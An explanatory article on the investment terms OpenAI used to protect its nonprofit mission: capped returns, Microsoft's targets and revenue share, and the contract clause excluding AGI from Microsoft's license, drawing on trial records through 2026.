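# Investment terms designed to protect a nonprofit AI lab's mission

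## OpenAI, its nonprofit parent and its investors

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and started taking investors' money in 2019. It wrote unusual terms into its contracts with investors to keep its charitable mission ahead of their profit. Over the next seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor for much of that time, renegotiated most of those terms.

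The name OpenAI refers to both a nonprofit and the for-profit company beneath it. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is a charity that took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The for-profit takes investment and employs the staff. It was first called OpenAI LP, then OpenAI Global, LLC, and has been called OpenAI Group PBC since October 2025.

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, commits the organization to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but includes no test for whether a system meets that definition and doesn't specify who decides. These omissions mattered little until contracts worth billions of dollars depended on the term.

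### Why a charity took investors

A charity can accept gifts and earn income, but it cannot sell shares in itself, because nobody may own its surplus. OpenAI therefore started with pledges of at least $1 billion from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other wealthy backers, as Fortune reported in 2019.

Computing costs soon strained this arrangement. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. According to these records, OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud in 2016 under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for a $10 million commitment. Sam Altman, who led OpenAI with Musk and later became its chief executive, negotiated a move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. He described the terms to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing over three years.

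In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, replied internally that the cost made the request a "non-starter". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case, so the record is partial, but it fits OpenAI's own account of the cost of computing.

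OpenAI (2019) gave its reasons for creating a for-profit when it announced the company on March 11, 2019. It wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It also wanted to offer employees something like start-up equity, which a charity cannot issue.

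Investors and employees with equity expect a return, but a charity's directors may not run it for private gain. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest ahead of one's own. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's stated purpose. OpenAI used the term more loosely in its charter, where it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It was more specific in the 2019 announcement, where it said the for-profit's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the charter.

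OpenAI's charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if its investors then received less, or nothing. This is the clearest example of how far the mission and investors' interests could diverge. The mission might require directors to take these steps, but directors bound to shareholders would find them very hard to justify. Smaller decisions create the same conflict, since holding a product back for more safety work also costs investors money.

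### The 2019 structure

OpenAI wrote that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, and it built a hybrid around a limited partnership. A limited partnership is a business with a general partner, who manages it, and limited partners, who contribute money or work and share in the returns. Limited partners ordinarily take no part in management and can lose no more than their stake.

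The nonprofit was the general partner in OpenAI LP, and the investors and employees were limited partners, so the nonprofit's board controlled the business. In March 2019 the board had eight members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the for-profit, and the other five came from outside. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and members with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

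The company that this board controlled was still small, with about 100 employees. OpenAI was working on new technology and had no commercial products. Its first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who also sat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI called its backers "mission-aligned". Microsoft, which invested four months later, was a public company with its own shareholders.

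### What Microsoft put in and what it received

Microsoft committed about $13 billion in three agreements, which GeekWire traces through the court documents.

| Date | Sum | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | First investment, with an option for a second billion |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Microsoft did not disclose it until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 |

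Microsoft paid the money over several years. It had paid $11.6 billion by September 30, 2025, according to a Microsoft filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

In return, Microsoft got a capped share of any profits. The 2019 agreement also made it OpenAI's exclusive provider of cloud computing, so OpenAI's growth would bring Azure more business. The agreement gave Microsoft a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, which let it use the technology within contractual limits while OpenAI kept ownership. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but it gained a consent right, the power to approve or block "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. It also came to receive a revenue share, a percentage of OpenAI's revenue that is separate from any return on the investment.

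A cap on investment returns does not limit an investor's income from commercial arrangements with the lab. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's revenue from Azure would far exceed any capped return. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, according to *Microsoft*, a summary of its disclosures by the investment newsletter techstock01. That is nearly twice the total Microsoft had committed to invest, though it is revenue, not profit.

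### The three protective terms

The *return cap* limited an investor's total return to a multiple of the sum invested (100 times for the first round), and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Under the *mission-first clause*, which every investor and employee signed, the for-profit's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The *AGI exclusion* left AGI out of Microsoft's license.

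The cap and the mission-first clause applied to all investors in the partnership, while the AGI exclusion applied only to Microsoft. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which Fortune (2025) described as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

OpenAI gave up the partnership model in October 2025, when its for-profit became a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. As part of this recapitalization, investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares.

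Accounts differ on whether the nonprofit still controls the company. GeekWire describes it as a minority shareholder in a company "it had once controlled". Mohamed (2025), in *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership*, reports that the new company remains under the nonprofit's control. A minority shareholder can control a company if it has special rights, such as the power to appoint directors, so the size of the nonprofit's stake does not by itself determine whether it has control.

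### Timeline, 2015 to late 2026

- December 2015: Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- November 2016: OpenAI and Microsoft announced their first partnership, with Azure as OpenAI's primary cloud.
- February 2018: Musk left the nonprofit's board.
- April 2018: OpenAI published its charter. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it on April 10.
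- March 11, 2019: OpenAI announced OpenAI LP and its capped returns.
- July 22, 2019: Microsoft announced its first investment, of $1 billion.
- March 2021: Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Microsoft invested a further $10 billion.
- November 17–21, 2023: The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive without consulting Microsoft. Altman returned four days later, with a new board in place.
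- December 27, 2024: OpenAI announced that it would unwind the capped-profit structure.
- May 2025: Under pressure from regulators and critics, OpenAI dropped its plan for a full conversion to a for-profit company and chose a version that kept the nonprofit's board in control, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025).
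- September 11, 2025: Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on the new structure, with 45 days to settle the final terms.
- October 28, 2025: The recapitalization closed. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Under a new agreement, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032, including models built after AGI.
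- February 2026: Amazon said that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) recounts.
- April 27, 2026: Microsoft announced an amended agreement. Its license became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue share payments would continue through 2030 whatever the progress of the technology, up to a total cap.
- May 18, 2026: A jury ruled against Musk in the lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit mission, as Fortune reported.
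- June 8, 2026: OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a public share offering, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave the company's valuation as $852 billion.
- September 2026: Altman ruled out an offering in 2026 and cited the work that safety and alignment would require, as reported by Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The window has moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.
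- October 2026: Microsoft reported that its agreements with OpenAI had brought in $10 billion in a single quarter, close to 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

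## How capped returns worked

Below the cap, an investor shared in OpenAI's profits much as a shareholder in an ordinary business would. How much the cap helped the mission therefore depended on how high it was set and how much of an investor's income fell under it.

### Setting the ceiling

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap in advance with each limited partner, rather than setting one for the whole company, and it also capped employees' returns. The first round's cap was 100 times the investment, which OpenAI called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected to agree to lower multiples as it made progress. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently meaning the cap for new investors.

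A high cap makes financial sense early on because most young companies never pay investors close to the maximum. Suppose an investor thinks a laboratory has a 1 in 50 chance of paying the full capped return and will otherwise pay nothing. With a 100x cap, the investment is worth twice its cost on average. With a 20x cap, it is worth 40 percent of its cost, so only someone willing to lose money for the mission would invest. If the laboratory then builds a successful product and the chance rises to 1 in 4, even a 20x cap makes the investment worth five times its cost. A laboratory that still offered 100x at that stage would be giving investors money that could have gone to its nonprofit.

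The contracts converted each multiple into a dollar sum called the target redemption amount. An investor who had received that sum had no further claim on profits. Distributions, the payments a company makes to its owners, counted toward the target over the life of the investment, but increases in the paper value of a stake did not.

Board members with financial stakes were also barred from voting on payouts. Payouts were among the Major Decisions that required investors' approval, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire reviewed.

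### A worked example

A hypothetical investor who puts in $10 million at a 20x cap, with a right to 5 percent of distributions, could receive at most $200 million.

| Total distributions | 5 percent share | Paid to the investor | Passed to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $4 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million |

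Once the company has distributed a total of $1 billion, the investor has made five times its money and the cap has had no effect. At $4 billion, the investor's share reaches the $200 million cap. After that, the 5 cents of every dollar that would have gone to the investor go to the nonprofit. By the time distributions total $20 billion, the nonprofit has collected $800 million from this one stake.

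The $4 billion threshold follows from the price the investor paid. Paying $10 million for 5 percent values the whole company at $200 million, and 20 times $200 million is $4 billion. More generally, a cap takes effect once total distributions reach the cap multiple times the company's value at the time of the investment.

Khosla Ventures paid $50 million for 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). That price valued OpenAI at $1 billion. With a 100x cap, Khosla could have received at most $5 billion, and OpenAI would have had to distribute $100 billion before Khosla reached that limit. The actual threshold was higher because OpenAI kept selling interests to new investors, and each sale reduced earlier investors' percentages.

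The 100x cap drew criticism from the start. In 2019 TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied, and reported a concern that the structure was "limited" in name only.

### The order of payment

Microsoft's share of profits was not a flat percentage like the one in the example. Kahn (2023), in *Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up with ChatGPT*, described the terms of the January 2023 investment from documents that Fortune had seen:

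1. Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered the $13 billion it had committed since 2019.
2. It would then receive 49 percent of profits until it reached a limit of $92 billion.
3. At that point its shares in OpenAI would pass to the nonprofit.

OpenAI would have needed about $17.3 billion in profits to complete the first step, since 75 percent of that is $13 billion. The length of the second step depends on whether the $92 billion limit includes the recovered $13 billion. Kahn assumed it did not, for a total return of $105 billion, which would have required OpenAI to earn about $205 billion before Microsoft's claim ended. Reports from the 2026 trial treat $92 billion as the entire return, which lowers the figure to about $179 billion. The trial reports are probably right, because the separate targets that make up the $92 billion are all round multiples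 of the sums invested.

Both figures were far off at the time. The documents showed that OpenAI expected to lose $544 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Kahn tried a scenario he considered hugely optimistic, in which OpenAI made $350 million in 2024 and doubled its profit every year after that. Even then, Microsoft would have needed about a decade to collect the full amount.

The nonprofit held a target of its own. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained the arrangement at the trial, which Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, covered. Under the 2023 agreement the nonprofit had a target of $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property with a stated value of $60.8 million. That is 100x, the same multiple as the first investors had. All the targets together came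 to $275 billion. The nonprofit would also receive the residual, meaning everything left after investors had received their targets. (The targets reportedly had a second use, as the basis of a profit test for AGI in Microsoft's license.)

Schizer's account differs slightly from Kahn's documents. Kahn described Microsoft's shares passing to the nonprofit as soon as Microsoft reached its own limit, as in the worked example. Schizer described a residual that began only after all investors had reached their limits. The difference affects how long the nonprofit would have waited, but not its total once OpenAI had paid every investor in full.

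Schizer objected that the nonprofit would get only about 2.2 percent of the first $275 billion, while Microsoft would get about 15 times as much. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was worth 15 times more. His comparison is accurate but covers only the money below the ceilings, where the nonprofit's share was always going to be small. The nonprofit's main asset was its claim to the money above them, which was worth nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. When the parties signed the agreement, OpenAI was valued at about $29 billion, less than a ninth of the $275 billion.

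### Targets in the court record

The trial exhibits give dollar figures for caps that OpenAI had described only as multiples. One exhibit lists early investors, including the University of Michigan, whose endowment invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT* lists the others as Khosla Ventures ($50 million), Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation ($50 million), a fund of the start-up investor Y Combinator ($10 million), and the trust of Paul Buchheit, an early Google engineer ($3 million). If all five had the 100x cap, their targets totaled $13.3 billion on $133 million invested.

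The $2 billion in the exhibit was the most that Michigan could receive under its original terms, whatever OpenAI became worth. Michigan would have received less if OpenAI had never distributed enough to reach that amount. The Next Web misread the exhibit when it reported that Michigan's stake was "now worth two billion", as did the Miami Herald when *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* described the sum as an estimate of the stake's worth at a public offering.

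Microsoft's $92 billion target was roughly seven times its investment of about $13 billion. That is an average across its investments, and the multiple fell steeply between 2019 and 2021. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a third-party dossier on the case, gives a separate target for each investment, citing an order the judge issued before the trial.

| Investor and date | Sum invested | Target | Multiple |
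|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, before July 2019 | $20 million | $2 billion | 100x |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20x |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6x |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6x |

OpenAI lowered the multiples as it had promised, and the 6x multiple of March 2021 fits Altman's remark about single digits. But the sums invested grew faster than the multiples fell. Microsoft's 2023 investment had a far lower multiple than Michigan's, yet it placed $60 billion in returns ahead of the nonprofit's residual, 30 times as much as Michigan's stake did.

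At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented the $92 billion as a sign of how well Microsoft had done. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the return could as easily have been zero or negative, and that Microsoft had spent heavily on OpenAI beyond the $13 billion. His point about risk is strongest for the first billion, which Microsoft invested when OpenAI had no commercial products. It is weaker for the $10 billion of January 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success, though the companies had begun negotiating that deal before ChatGPT's release.

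### The 20 percent annual increase

The dollar targets would rise over time. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo that gave the $92 billion figure. A footnote showed the sum rising by 20 percent a year from 2025, GeekWire reported from the trial. Luciano-Adams adds that the target would also rise with inflation.

The increases compound, so four 20 percent increases multiply the target by about 2.07, from $92 billion to about $191 billion before any adjustment for inflation. If inflation ran at 3 percent and the contract added it to the 20 percent, the result would be about $211 billion.

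The increase may have applied to only part of the total target. Ithildin mentions it only beside the $60 billion target for the 2023 investment. If the other $32 billion stayed fixed, the total grew more slowly.

| Increases | 20 percent on all $92 billion | 20 percent on the 2023 investment only |
|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| One | $110 billion | $104 billion |
| Two | $132 billion | $118 billion |
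| Three | $159 billion | $136 billion |
| Four | $191 billion | $156 billion |

The testimony supports the larger figures. Molo told the court that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years, which is true only if the increases applied to the whole amount. Schizer spoke of increases for investors in general. Molo represented Musk and Schizer testified for him, so neither was neutral, but Nadella confirmed the memo's figures.

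It is also unclear whether the 20 percent increase applied to the whole target or only to the part that OpenAI had not yet paid. If Microsoft had already received $40 billion of its $92 billion target when an increase took effect, an increase on the whole target would leave $70.4 billion outstanding, while an increase on the unpaid $52 billion would leave $62.4 billion. Luciano-Adams reports that the increases continued "until the target was met", which fits both versions. The difference never mattered in practice because OpenAI was losing money and had no profits to distribute, so the unpaid part was the whole target.

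Even if the 20 percent annual increase applied only to the unpaid part, it would have been expensive for the nonprofit, because it works like interest on a debt. On $92 billion, the increase would be $18.4 billion a year, and the outstanding claim would grow unless OpenAI paid Microsoft at least that much. GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue, before costs, at a little over $20 billion.

The parties had agreed to the increase by January 2023, the date of Smith's memo, most likely as part of that month's $10 billion investment. The Economist reported later in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year, but OpenAI did not announce the change. The memo became public on May 11, 2026, when Musk's lawyers questioned Nadella about it. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) dates the disclosure of the $92 billion goal to the same day, although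 Fortune had published that figure three years earlier. The caps had already ended in October 2025, after one increase at most.

A reasonable argument for a rising cap is that a fixed cap gives investors a reason to want profits quickly, since a fixed sum loses value the longer they wait for it. If OpenAI's board held back a product for a year of safety work, investors with a rising cap would lose less from the delay. But the nonprofit would bear that cost instead because, as Schizer testified, every increase in investors' targets comes out of the residual. A board that wanted to slow down would have had to accept less money for its own charity.

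The rate was also high. A 6x cap that rises 20 percent a year passes 100x after 16 increases. If profits from AGI took two decades to arrive, investors from 2023 would have had a higher cap than the 100x OpenAI gave its first backers.

### Whether the ceiling was low enough to matter

OpenAI designed the cap for a future in which AGI made it extraordinarily rich. In 2019 it expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. Altman said that a company with AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

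Under the 2023 targets, with no annual increases, investors and employees would have received about $269 billion of the first $1 trillion in distributions, and the nonprofit about $731 billion. The nonprofit would have received everything after that. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi argues that profits above $1 trillion make up most of the money OpenAI might make across all its possible futures. If so, the nonprofit's residual claim was worth more than all the investors' claims combined, even though it paid nothing in most ordinary futures.

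These calculations are sensitive to the annual increase. Four increases on every investor's target would have cut the nonprofit's share of the first $1 trillion from $731 billion to about $442 billion. Investors who joined after 2023 would have reduced it further, since their targets would also have come first. Even if OpenAI had succeeded and distributed $200 billion over its life, there would have been no residual, so the cap was more like insurance against an extreme concentration of wealth than a source of income for a charity.

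Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap would limit returns much. In an email to Nadella and other executives on July 14, 2019, eight days before Microsoft announced its first investment, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies. She was probably comparing the $20 billion target on Microsoft's first billion with the market value of listed companies. "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", she added, and left the decision to Altman. Her view is credible because her job was to judge the investment, and she had no reason to belittle a limit on Microsoft's own returns in a private email.

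Her doubts looked sound in 2019, but OpenAI grew so much that the cap became a real constraint on Microsoft, its largest investor. When Microsoft exchanged its capped interest for ordinary shares in October 2025, it valued its stake at about $135 billion. Its target at that point was at most $110 billion before inflation, and it might have waited many years to receive that amount. The cap ended at the same time. The nonprofit gave up its residual and now holds what OpenAI's *Our structure* calls "conventional equity".

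### Incentives below the ceiling and income outside it

A cap changes an investor's incentives only when returns could plausibly reach it. OpenAI had no profits between 2019 and 2025, and every investor was far below the cap. Each additional dollar of profit was worth as much to them as it would have been without a cap, so the cap gave them no reason to be patient about products or to accept a costly delay for safety.

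Former employees told Kahn that even Microsoft's first investment, with returns capped at 20x, had pushed OpenAI toward commercial products and large language models at the expense of other research. Kahn observed that Microsoft might not care whether OpenAI ever reached AGI, as long as its output was commercially useful. These are recollections and one journalist's inference, and OpenAI might well have concentrated on language models anyway because they worked so well. But the cap would not have counteracted such pressure, because it only determined who would own a windfall. The board still made the decisions along the way, subject to whatever influence investors had over it.

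The cap did not cover Microsoft's cloud sales to OpenAI, which Hood had expected to exceed any capped return. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, according to GeekWire, more than two and a half times the original $92 billion target. The two sums are not directly comparable, because Microsoft has to build and run data centers to earn the $250 billion, whereas a distribution would have cost it nothing further.

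The revenue share weakened the cap more directly, because it came out of OpenAI's sales before anyone calculated a profit. A company with revenue of $10 billion and costs of $12 billion, for example, has nothing to distribute to its investors or its nonprofit, but a partner with a 10 percent revenue share still collects $1 billion. Those payments also reduce later profits, which makes it less likely that distributions will ever exceed the investors' targets and reach the nonprofit.

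Until April 2026 the revenue share had no overall limit. OpenAI and Microsoft then agreed on one, which Reuters, citing The Information, put at $38 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimated saving to OpenAI of $97 billion through 2030. Together these figures imply Microsoft could have expected about $135 billion under the old terms, more than the entire return the earlier cap on returns had allowed on its $13 billion investment.

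## How Microsoft's license excluded AGI

The return cap did not apply to what Microsoft earned by building OpenAI's models into its own products under its license. Without an exception, that license would have covered AGI too. The license excluded AGI, so Microsoft could sell the technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI but had no right to AGI itself.

### A license for "pre-AGI technologies"

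When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment on July 22, 2019, it wrote that the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus (OpenAI, 2019). It chose instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. The licenses would pay for further research, and OpenAI would keep any resulting AGI.

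OpenAI's founders had argued for years about who would control AGI. In September 2017, when Musk wanted to run a planned for-profit company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that the proposed structure offered a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Their email appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of trial exhibits. A company with exclusive rights to AGI would raise much the same worry as one person controlling it.

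Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the exclusion in 2019 because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (June 2025). Emails from the time support this. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues in early 2018 that he had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI when he visited OpenAI a year earlier, GeekWire reports. By June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Microsoft wanted help with that problem soon, and in exchange it gave up rights to a technology it didn't expect to exist for a long time.

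The license gave Microsoft copies of OpenAI's models. In October 2020 Altman texted Musk that Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, to use in its own products, while OpenAI remained free to release its work itself. Musk was not reassured, and in May 2023, when a lawyer for him was arranging to review OpenAI's documents, he wrote of a concern that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

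### The definition in the contract

The 2019 contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of an item from The Verge.

This is almost the charter's wording, but the charter uses the plural "systems", which could have mattered in a dispute. If a lab built one system that outperformed programmers, another that outperformed accountants, and so on through most of the economy, it could claim to have met the charter's definition even though no single system met the contract's.

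In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI described AGI quite differently from the contract it signed that month. It said an AGI would master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. That description concerns expertise and breadth, not economic value. A system could make discoveries in physics and composition and still be unable to do most ordinary jobs, while another might do most jobs slightly better than the people who hold them and never reach the level of a Curie.

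### What would have followed a declaration

OpenAI wrote on its website in 2023 that the nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. The board had six members at the time, according to Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), and none of them represented Microsoft. The published terms defined AGI but gave the board no tests or thresholds for deciding when it had been attained.

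Once the board determined that a system was AGI, Microsoft's intellectual property licenses and other commercial terms would not cover it, because they "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models, so its existing products would still work, but they would run on aging models while competitors and OpenAI itself moved on to better ones.

The effect on later models is less clear. OpenAI's wording excluded a *system* that met the definition. If OpenAI had declared AGI and a month later released a small phone model that fell far short of AGI, that model might still have counted as pre-AGI technology on a literal reading, and Microsoft could have used it. Press accounts described a broader cutoff. Futurism, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the partnership would end and that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's future products. In practice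 the two readings might have had the same result, since a lab that had AGI would probably use it to build everything else, and OpenAI could then argue that every later model was derived from AGI.

A declaration of AGI would also have affected payments. The "other commercial terms" probably included Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 Reuters commentary, puts that share at about 20 percent and says the payments would essentially end if AGI arrived. Twenty percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would be about $2.6 billion, and by the end of that year revenue was running at an annual rate of more than $20 billion. The for-profit that the board controlled would therefore have been better off financially the sooner the board declared AGI.

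Microsoft would apparently have kept its capped share of profits after a declaration of AGI, because that share came from its investment and not from the license. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2023 hypothetical by Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, in which the board pays investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit.

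Microsoft could reportedly challenge a declaration of AGI only by suing. A court would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. American contract law generally requires a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, so Microsoft could have argued that OpenAI had declared AGI to escape the revenue share. Even a strong case might have taken years, and Microsoft would have been without OpenAI's models during that time unless a judge ordered OpenAI to keep supplying them.

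In 2019, OpenAI promised to develop a platform inside Azure that would "scale to AGI", with Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. The first AGI might therefore have run in Microsoft's data centers. The license's exclusion of AGI could make it unlawful for Microsoft to exploit such a system, but OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's computers to run it.

Reports conflict on whether the exclusion could have had any effect before 2030. In December 2024, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Six months later, The Information reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. The later account is more convincing because it matches what OpenAI had published and explains why Microsoft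 spent much of 2025 demanding access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. That demand would have been far less urgent if Microsoft already had such access through 2030.

### Sufficient AGI and the $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a second test, called *sufficient AGI*. The Information obtained documents in which OpenAI described the test to investors, and Willison quotes them from a TechCrunch summary. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

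The figure came from the return caps. Microsoft's target of $92 billion and the first backers' probable targets of $13.3 billion add up to about $105 billion. This is close to the reported figure and far below the $275 billion total for all the targets in the 2023 agreement, so the test was probably based on Microsoft and the first backers alone. If the contract referred to the targets rather than a fixed sum, their 20 percent annual increase would also have raised the threshold for AGI each year.

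It also matters whose profits the test counted. Microsoft received only part of each year's profits, so OpenAI would have had to earn about $179 billion to pay Microsoft $92 billion. A system able to earn $100 billion in total would meet the test as The Information described it, but that would not have been enough to pay Microsoft in full.

The two tests also differed in who had the final say. Wired reported in June 2025 that the nonprofit's board could still declare AGI on its own, but that Microsoft had to approve any finding that OpenAI had reached sufficient AGI.

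| | AGI | Sufficient AGI |
|---|---|---|
| In the contract since | 2019 | 2023, reportedly |
| Standard | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| Who decides | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft's means of objecting | A lawsuit, reportedly | Withholding approval |

Accounts differ on how the tests fitted together. According to The Decoder, a system had to meet both the capability requirement and the profit requirement. If so, the board lost its sole power over the exclusion in 2023, because Microsoft could block any declaration by refusing to approve the profit finding. In Wired's account, the board kept its own power. Microsoft's behavior in 2025 fits Wired's version better, since a company that could already veto a declaration would have had little reason to fight to remove the clause.

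On either reading, OpenAI told the public less than it told its investors. OpenAI said on its website in 2023 that the board determined when the company had attained AGI, and the passages that Fanatical Futurist and CryptoSlate quoted do not mention profit or Microsoft's approval. The profit test became public only when The Information reported it at the end of 2024. Until then, anyone who relied on the website would have thought the safeguard was simpler, and possibly stronger, than it was.

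The profit test is an odd safeguard against commercial control. OpenAI had excluded AGI from the license so that no company would own something so powerful, but under the profit test a system would leave Microsoft's license only when it could earn enough to pay Microsoft its full return. A system could be dangerous or politically transformative long before that. The test makes more sense from an investor's point of view, because it protected Microsoft from losing its license before OpenAI could pay what it owed.

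The contract also restricted Microsoft's own research. According to Wired, Microsoft could not use OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI, either alone or with others. Microsoft had copies of OpenAI's models, so without this rule it could easily have evaded the exclusion by training the last pre-AGI model further and claiming the result as its own. The headline of The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes a broader restriction, not limited to the use of OpenAI's technology. If the broader version is right, Microsoft depended entirely on OpenAI for AGI, which OpenAI could withhold.

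### The tests applied to OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI never declared AGI under these terms, so nobody had to apply either test to a real system. OpenAI's systems and finances in late 2026 are a reasonable case on which to try both tests.

Whether OpenAI's systems pass the capability test depends on what counts as work. They now carry out long programming tasks on their own and have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so they would pass easily if the contract covered only such work. But much paid work is physical, and software alone cannot nurse a patient or repair a roof. The systems therefore fail if "most economically valuable work" means most of what people earn wages for. If it means most of the work people do at a computer, a board could make a serious case that they pass, although it would need to show that the systems can reliably do whole jobs and not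 only many of the tasks within them.

The definition also doesn't say whether a system has to outperform the average worker or the best. Reuters asks whether anyone could measure performance without deploying a system in the real world, especially where legal or ethical concerns slow its use. A system might diagnose illness better than doctors and still do almost no medical work because the law doesn't allow it to practice. The value of many jobs is also hard to define.

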